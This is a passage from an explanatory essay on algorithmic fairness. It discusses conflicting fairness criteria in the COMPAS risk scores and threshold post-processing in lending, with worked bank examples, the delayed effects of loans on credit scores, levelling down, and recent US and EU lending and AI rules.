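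The two parts of "unfairness" can disadvantage different people. At the same COMPAS rating, Black defendants reoffended more often, so a white defendant could complain that the rating was too lenient on Black defendants. Among people with the same later record, Black defendants had worse ratings, so a Black defendant could complain that the rating was too harsh on them. The identity adds both parts together. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a small total doesn't guarantee that every gap is small.

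The identity also has a version for numerical outcomes, such as costs, where the impossibility does not always hold. Suppose repair bills are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and a model predicts $250 for every bill in the lower half and $750 for every bill in the upper half. One group makes up 10 percent of the people in the lower half and 90 percent in the upper half, but within each half, bills are distributed the same way in both groups. The model is calibrated for both groups, since in each group bills average $250 among people with a prediction of $250, and $750 among people with a prediction of $750. People with the same bill also get the same prediction, regardless of group. Both criteria are met even though the groups' average bills differ greatly and the predictions are far from perfect.

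The example depends on the prediction jumping from $250 to $750 as bills cross $500. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility still holds if the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome and the group's share only rises, or only falls, as the outcome grows. Many ordinary models probably behave like this, because they pull predictions towards the average. The binary theorem therefore doesn't automatically extend to an insurer's cost forecasts, but an insurer can't assume its forecasts are exempt.

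### No list is complete

The theorem on finite lists, which Matsui Smola and Smola published in May 2026, is a different kind of claim because it holds even when base rates are equal and every criterion on the list is met.

They start from the fact that many fairness criteria compare an average between two groups. Statistical parity, for example, compares the share of people above a threshold, which is the average of a quantity that is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. Suppose an auditor confirms that equal shares of both groups score above 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The shares may still differ at 0.6, and if they match there too, they may differ at 0.65. Unless the two groups' data are distributed identically, they always differ on some further average.

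This is a good reason not to certify fairness on the basis of a checklist, but it doesn't show that the next failure will matter to anyone. By this standard, the list remains incomplete if the groups differ in any respect, even one with no bearing on the decision. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen criteria can leave very little undetected. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two was too small to measure. However, those two were mathematical summaries of the data that a court would not recognise as criteria.

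They conclude that designers should choose criteria deliberately for the people affected, and suggest equal error rates for criminal justice and equal selection rates for hiring. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether such criteria measure fairness at all.

### Hedden's coins

The theorems are much less troubling if some of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that some are not, using a thought experiment about coins. In a simplified version, 200 people are divided between two rooms, and each holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

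| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 at 80%, 50 at 20% | 50 at 60%, 50 at 40% |
| People who get heads, on average | 50 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 80% | 60% |

The program treats every coin the same way, whatever room it is in, and nobody could predict better. It doesn't seem unfair to anyone, yet it violates both equal error rates and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. If one room had more of the high coins, it would violate statistical parity too. Of the criteria Hedden considered, only calibration within groups remained a possible requirement of fairness.

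Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that judging someone by the behaviour of others calls for stricter conditions: a coin's chance belongs to that coin, while a defendant's score comes from what other people with similar records did. Being lumped together with strangers is a common complaint about risk scores. But they still have to explain why the remedy should be equal error rates, since a score with equal error rates judges people by the behaviour of others just as much.

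A simpler weakness of the analogy is that the program has complete information about each coin. COMPAS has only a defendant's answers and record, which may be less informative for one group than for another. When error rates differ in real data, the cause may be the spread of true risk, as in the rooms, or poor information. Hedden's example shows that a difference in error rates doesn't prove unfairness by itself, but it doesn't justify ignoring the difference.

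Critics point out that a calibrated score can still be unfair. A lender could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes, and be perfectly calibrated while refusing every reliable borrower in a poor district. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness either, because people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias and there is no reason to hold algorithms to a different rule. The chapter therefore allows correcting scores afterwards to even out false positive rates.

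### The objection to comparing error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reached a similar conclusion from statistics in 2018. A false positive rate averages over everyone in a group who did not reoffend, including people far below the cutoff, so it depends on how risk is spread through the group as well as on how the court treats people. Two groups can have different error rates even when the same cutoff is applied to accurate estimates, as the two rooms do. Long (2020) also concludes in *Fairness in machine learning* that equality of false positive rates does not measure fairness.

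A group's false positive rate can fall even as the group is treated worse. In the Broward data, if the police had also arrested about 1,640 harmless Black residents and COMPAS had given them all low scores, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen to the rate for white defendants. The same 805 people would still have been wrongly flagged, and many more would have gone to jail for no good reason.

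The flag rates also support the objection. Among Black defendants, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged was 27 percentage points higher than the share of non-reoffenders it flagged. Among white defendants, the difference was 29 points. By this measure the score was about equally informative for both groups, which suggests that much of the gap in error rates comes from where the cutoff falls in each group's distribution of scores.

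In a talk abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, Goel also warns that forcing such rates to match can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In the adjusted figures for COMPAS, the court misses about 470 more Black reoffenders, and if their victims are mostly Black too, the harm falls on the same community. He usually prefers to treat people with similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available.

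This advice depends on how well the estimates measure danger. COMPAS predicts arrest, and if the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a Black defendant and a white defendant with equal estimates do not pose an equal danger. Error rates are calculated from the same arrest records, so biased arrests are an argument against relying on either the estimates or the error rates.

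A better answer starts from the consequences for defendants. Chouldechova considers a policy under which flagged people receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then

(maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates.

If a high-risk flag means six extra months in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants spend on average 1.3 months longer there than white defendants. Someone can object to this difference without believing that equal error rates define fairness.

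But equalising the false positive rates would be a poor remedy on its own. A court could do it by wrongly flagging about 320 more white defendants, which would not help any Black defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from complaints that would hold however others were treated. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged have both kinds. Equal rates can resolve the comparative complaint, but the other requires fewer mistakes or milder consequences for those flagged.

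### Changing what depends on the score

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the dispute is too narrow, because comparing a score's error rates means taking the decision as given and looking at it in isolation. Green calls this approach formal fairness and argues that it can make a system look fair while the system deepens oppression. He proposes substantive fairness instead, which means examining why base rates differ between groups and whether so much should depend on the prediction. A government might reduce the poverty and heavy policing that lead to more arrests in one group. It might also stop jailing people based on a forecast, or offer those at high risk treatment or help with housing instead.

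Green wants to change the first factor in Chouldechova's formula for penalties. If a flag added one month to a defendant's penalty instead of six, the average difference between Black and white non-reoffenders would shrink from 1.3 months to about six days, with the same score. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, also wants to judge the whole system, because an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. Kentucky's bail reform supports his view, since most of the racial gap there arose after the scoring.

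Kentucky also shows how hard Green's programme is to carry out, because judges there gradually returned to their old habits. Base rates change even more slowly, and a judge who must decide tonight whether to release a defendant cannot wait for them to change. Milder treatment may also lead to serious harm by some of the people released.

The criteria still conflict when risk scores are used to offer help instead of punishment. If a county's treatment programme has places for only some defendants, the harmful mistake is to overlook someone who needs one. COMPAS rated 48 percent of white reoffenders as lower risk, compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders, so white defendants would have the stronger complaint if the same scores were used to allocate places.

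## Lending: correcting decisions instead of data

Post-processing is the most direct way to make a system meet a chosen fairness criterion, because it changes only the finished model's scores or thresholds. Researchers have studied it most closely in lending, where they found that decisions can meet a criterion exactly and still leave borrowers worse off.

### Four ways to set the threshold

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with data on each person's race and whether they defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best loans, and 82 percent of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers do not default,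 and calculated its most profitable thresholds under each criterion.

| Policy | What is equal across races | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | The cutoff score | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | Approval rate among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | Approval rate among people who would repay, and among people who would default | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | Approval rate among all applicants | 69.8% |

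"Positive" here means repayment, so a true positive is a good borrower who gets a loan. Even the single threshold falls slightly short of the maximum, because the same score meant a somewhat different risk in each group.

With a single threshold for all groups, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Requiring statistical parity reversed this difference. Requiring equal true positive rates removed it, and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as statistical parity did.

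Equal error rates cost the lender more because the scores predicted repayment best for white people. A lender that equalises only the true positive rates can still use this accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default. With equal error rates it cannot, because it must judge every group only as accurately as the group whose repayment the scores predict worst. One threshold per group is not enough for this, so the lender sets two for each group and approves people who score between them by lottery. In the study, equalising error rates made it slightly harder for good borrowers of every race to get a loan.

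The method needs only summary statistics on scores, repayment and race. It also shifts the burden of poor predictions from applicants to the lender, which gives the lender a reason to improve them. But Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using post-processing only when that is no longer possible. They also want a reliable record of the outcome, which the hiring data lacked.

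*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for equalising error rates. It then removes the remaining conflict with predictive parity by changing the stakes of the decision.

### A small bank

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans at a bank that earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $400 when one defaults. The bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80 percent chance of repaying. It sorts applicants by score into three bands, and people in the same band are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to.

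| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 650 | 20 | $50 |
| 70% | 160 | 30 | −$50 |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | −$300 |

A bank that wants only profit approves the top band, which includes 585 of the 735 good borrowers in group A (80 percent) but only 18 of the 49 in group B (37 percent).

To equalise these rates, the bank also approves group B's middle band. That adds 21 good borrowers, so it now approves 39 of 49, or 80 percent. Statistical parity requires the bank to approve 65 people from group B, to match its 65 percent approval rate for group A. Fifteen of them come from the lowest band, and only three of those 15 will repay.

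| Policy | Approved, A and B | Good borrowers approved, A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 65% and 20% | 80% and 37% | $33,500 |
| Equal true positive rates | 65% and 50% | 80% and 80% | $32,000 |
| Statistical parity | 65% and 65% | 80% and 86% | $27,500 |

Equal true positive rates cost the bank about 4 percent of its profit, and parity costs it 18 percent. With equal true positive rates, the bank still approves 25 percent of future defaulters in group A and 22 percent in group B, so equal error rates would require a further adjustment.

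### When a loan does harm

A default also hurts the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used the credit records of Black and white people from the same data to study this. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repaying, a loan raises the expected score only if

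75p > 150(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

In general, the chance of repaying must exceed L / (L + G), where L is the number of points lost in a default and G is the number gained by repaying.

The small bank breaks even on loans with an 80 percent chance of repayment, while borrowers break even at 67 percent. Between those two points, a loan loses the bank money on average but helps the borrower. Below 67 percent, both can expect to lose. The average loan raises a borrower's score by 52.5 points in the top band and 7.5 points in the middle band, but lowers it by 105 points in the bottom band.

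The effect on a group is the sum, over all scores, of

share of the group with that score × share of them approved × expected change in score.

The group's average score falls if the losses from loans below the borrowers' break-even point outweigh the gains from loans above it. In group B, the average score rises by 10.5 points with a single threshold and by 12.8 with equal true positive rates. Under statistical parity, which makes approval rates equal across groups, it falls by 3 points, so by this measure the group would have been better off if the bank had lent it nothing.

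Liu and colleagues prove that statistical parity can harm a disadvantaged group when the group is a small enough share of applicants and lending to it at the majority's rate would lower its average score. Parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate, and when the disadvantaged group is small, the bank loses less by making some bad loans to it than by turning away many profitable majority customers. On the real credit records, parity lowered the expected scores of Black borrowers if a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned. If a default cost ten times as much, the lender was so cautious that no criterion caused a decline.

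Requiring equal true positive rates did no harm on these records, but under some conditions it also leads to too many loans, and under others it leads the bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. Seeking profit alone cannot lower a group's average score in this model if the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's.

The results depend on the assumed 75 and 150 points, and on treating a refusal as having no effect. A credit score is also a narrow measure of well-being, since a person might use a loan for training that benefits them years later. If the lender underestimates how many people in a group will repay, the extra loans are less risky than the lender thinks, and a fairness criterion is less likely to do harm.

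As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's expected score while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. The small bank would approve group B's top two bands. This happens to match the decision under equal true positive rates, but the bank would reach it by considering whom a loan helps. It would also need a trustworthy model of how loans affect people, which is harder to obtain than a record of who repaid.

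In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) later used the same assumptions to study whether fairness might pay for itself. Approving applicants just below the lender's break-even point costs the lender almost nothing, and those who repay return with better scores. Suppose approval leaves these applicants less costly to serve, on average, than rejection would. The researchers prove that for any policy giving fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy would then later cost the lender no more and treat the worse-off group at least as well. This result holds when fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group. If it means closing the gap between groups, the lender's gains on one group must also outweigh its losses on the other.

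The comparison covers only the population after the first round of loans, so it doesn't count what the lender lost in that round. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender who measures success by accuracy can appear to gain when borrowers default and their credit standing falls, because they are easier to reject correctly next time.

### Eight evaluations

The credit studies calculated thresholds from summary data on whole populations. In practice, a team has to set them from a limited sample and apply them to new people. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a widely used tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations covering courts, income, law school, health, education and lending, two of which used the same law school data.

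Narla measured the gap in selection rates between the most and least favoured groups. With statistical parity as the target, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after, with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
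| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 | |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 | 18.7 (from 38.5), without groups under 30 people |
| School mathematics, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | 0.7, with thresholds set on fresh records |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 | |

Most of the failures at the high end came from how Narla set or measured the thresholds. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, too few for a meaningful rate. With groups this small excluded, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The school model had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records did not suit new pupils, but thresholds chosen on records left out of training worked well.

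In the three cases that were already nearly fair, the gaps grew by only 0.1 to 2.2 points. Two of those cases compared types of business rather than groups of people. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but Narla's advice to check the size of a gap before correcting it takes little effort to follow.

A result for the online lender Lending Club is more worrying. One model flagged people in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as people in the highest. After the correction, the ratio was almost exactly 1, but the share flagged had risen from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income quarter, although only 20 percent of all borrowers defaulted. An auditor who saw only the ratio would have reported a success. Part of the rise may be unrelated to fairness, because the tool also chose thresholds to suit a different measure of accuracy from the one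 the original model used.

### Levelling down

The cheapest way for the small bank to meet statistical parity depends on the size of group B. If B made up a quarter of the applicants, loans to group B's lowest band would cost the bank more than it could earn on the matching loans to group A, so it would instead approve 50 percent of each group. Group A's approval rate would fall from 65 to 50 percent, and the bank would turn away people with a 90 percent chance of repaying.

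*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. It gives the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more of those cases but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by raising the threshold for white patients. The system then meets the fairness criterion, but it misses more cancers in white patients and finds no more in Black patients.

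Developers rarely set out to lower the better-off group's results. They ask a tool for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness criterion, and changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups include such decisions, so the tool approves doubtful cases in the worse-off group and rejects doubtful cases in the better-off one. Closing the gap only by approving more people in the worse-off group would mean overriding predictions that are more certain. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, both reduced the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's results. The usual reports didn't show this because they gave only the difference between the groups. The paper also cites a review of image-recognition systems in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group.

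Levelling down has also happened in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it chose who saw certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced differences between groups on the settlement's own measures. The change also raised advertisers' costs, so advertisements for opportunities reached fewer people.

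Defenders of outcome measurement reply that the problem is demanding only equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves propose minimum rates, such as the share of cancers that a system must find in each group. Baumann would keep the equality requirement but add a baseline for each group, so that nobody can meet the requirement by levelling down. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a policy that targets the worse-off group's burden, instead of the gap between groups, never lowers any group's approval rate.

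These replies work if what they protect is good for people. Suppose a regulator told the bank to keep group A's approval rate at 65 percent and match it in group B. The bank would then have to make the loans to group B's lowest band that reduced the group's average score. The minimum approval rate would level up the decisions but not their effects. It also can't remove scarcity. If a bank has a fixed sum to lend, approving more people in one group means approving fewer in another, which Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count as levelling down.

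### Equal results, unequal reasoning

A lender's model can also treat groups differently yet produce equal results, because opposite biases can cancel out. Ferrara describes a test for this. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each applicant's score, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions alone. If the second model predicts better than chance, the lender's model is treating the groups differently.

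This is a demanding standard. If a lender scores everyone by income under one rule, and one group earns less, income's contribution to the score will differ between the groups and the second model will detect the difference. Some people would call that discrimination by proxy, and others a correct judgement of who can repay.

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that results alone cannot settle this kind of dispute. They describe two scores. The first uses something like the language people speak at home, which adds no information about repayment once their group is known. The second uses only wealth, which determines repayment directly but is unequally distributed. They chose numbers that give both cases the same statistics on group, score and repayment. Any criterion based only on those three quantities therefore gives both scores the same result, although most people would object more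 to the first. An auditor has to know what the features mean to tell the scores apart, so judging a system by its results doesn't remove the need to examine its data.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Another reply to the critics does not require group thresholds. Many models can predict repayment about equally well but make mistakes about different people. Suppose two models each approve 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the approved borrowers default under each model. The first model might approve 30 percent of applicants from a minority group and the second 38 percent. A lender that uses the first model turns away more minority applicants for no benefit. Lawyers call the second model a less discriminatory alternative.

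To find one, a lender trains many versions with different features and settings, discards those that predict noticeably worse, and picks the remaining version with the smallest gap between groups. The lender needs to know or estimate people's groups during this search, but the finished model doesn't use them, and everyone faces the same threshold.

Several results suggest that such alternatives are common. The three hospital models with different targets had similar accuracy, but one selected nearly twice as many Black patients as another. In Narla's law school data, post-processing reduced the gap by 96 to 97 percent for three models, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for two of them and by only one point for the third.

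However, a search may find nothing better, especially if repayment rates really differ between groups. A lender that compares hundreds of models on the same records will also probably find one that looks fair by chance, so it should check the model it chooses on new applicants. And if the repayment records are biased, all the models will look more accurate than they are.

### What American law allows

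The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin, religion and several other traits. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars them from considering these traits when they assess creditworthiness, with a limited exception for age, so they may not set a different threshold for each race. Of the four policies that Hardt and colleagues compared, only the single threshold clearly complies. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so many can test their models for racial disparities only by estimating race from surnames and addresses.

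Regulation B also long had a rule about results, the "effects test", which dates from 1977 according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Under this test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory practice would also meet that need. The test gave lenders a strong legal reason to search for alternative models.

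The federal government has abandoned that rule. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to remove disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule for lending. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency deleted the effects test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, which had been a legal way to direct loans to disadvantaged groups. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and that the rule took effect on 21 July.

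Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination. The courts will ultimately decide what the Act means. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, a separate law under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015.

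A lender may still voluntarily search for a less discriminatory model, but its legal position is weaker than before. The main federal reason to search is gone, and a critic could argue that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups itself uses race.

### What European law asks of data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

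The original Article 10 also lets these developers process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and later delete the sensitive information. American lenders outside the mortgage market have no comparable general permission to collect such information.

The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to systems that are not high-risk.

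| Rule | What it regulates |
|---|---|
| US ban on counting race or sex in credit decisions | The information a lender uses |
| US effects test for credit, 1977 to July 2026 | Results |
| US Fair Housing Act, for mortgages | The lender's treatment of applicants, and results |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Training and test data |
| EU equality law | Treatment, and results |

Article 10 sets no limit on the gap between groups in approvals or errors. The small bank could have accurate, complete and representative records, have its developers examine them as carefully as the article requires, and still approve 65 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Anyone objecting to that gap would have to rely on European equality law. If the groups differed by race or sex, a neutral rule that put one of them at a particular disadvantage would need an objective justification, and the bank would probably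 cite its repayment rates.
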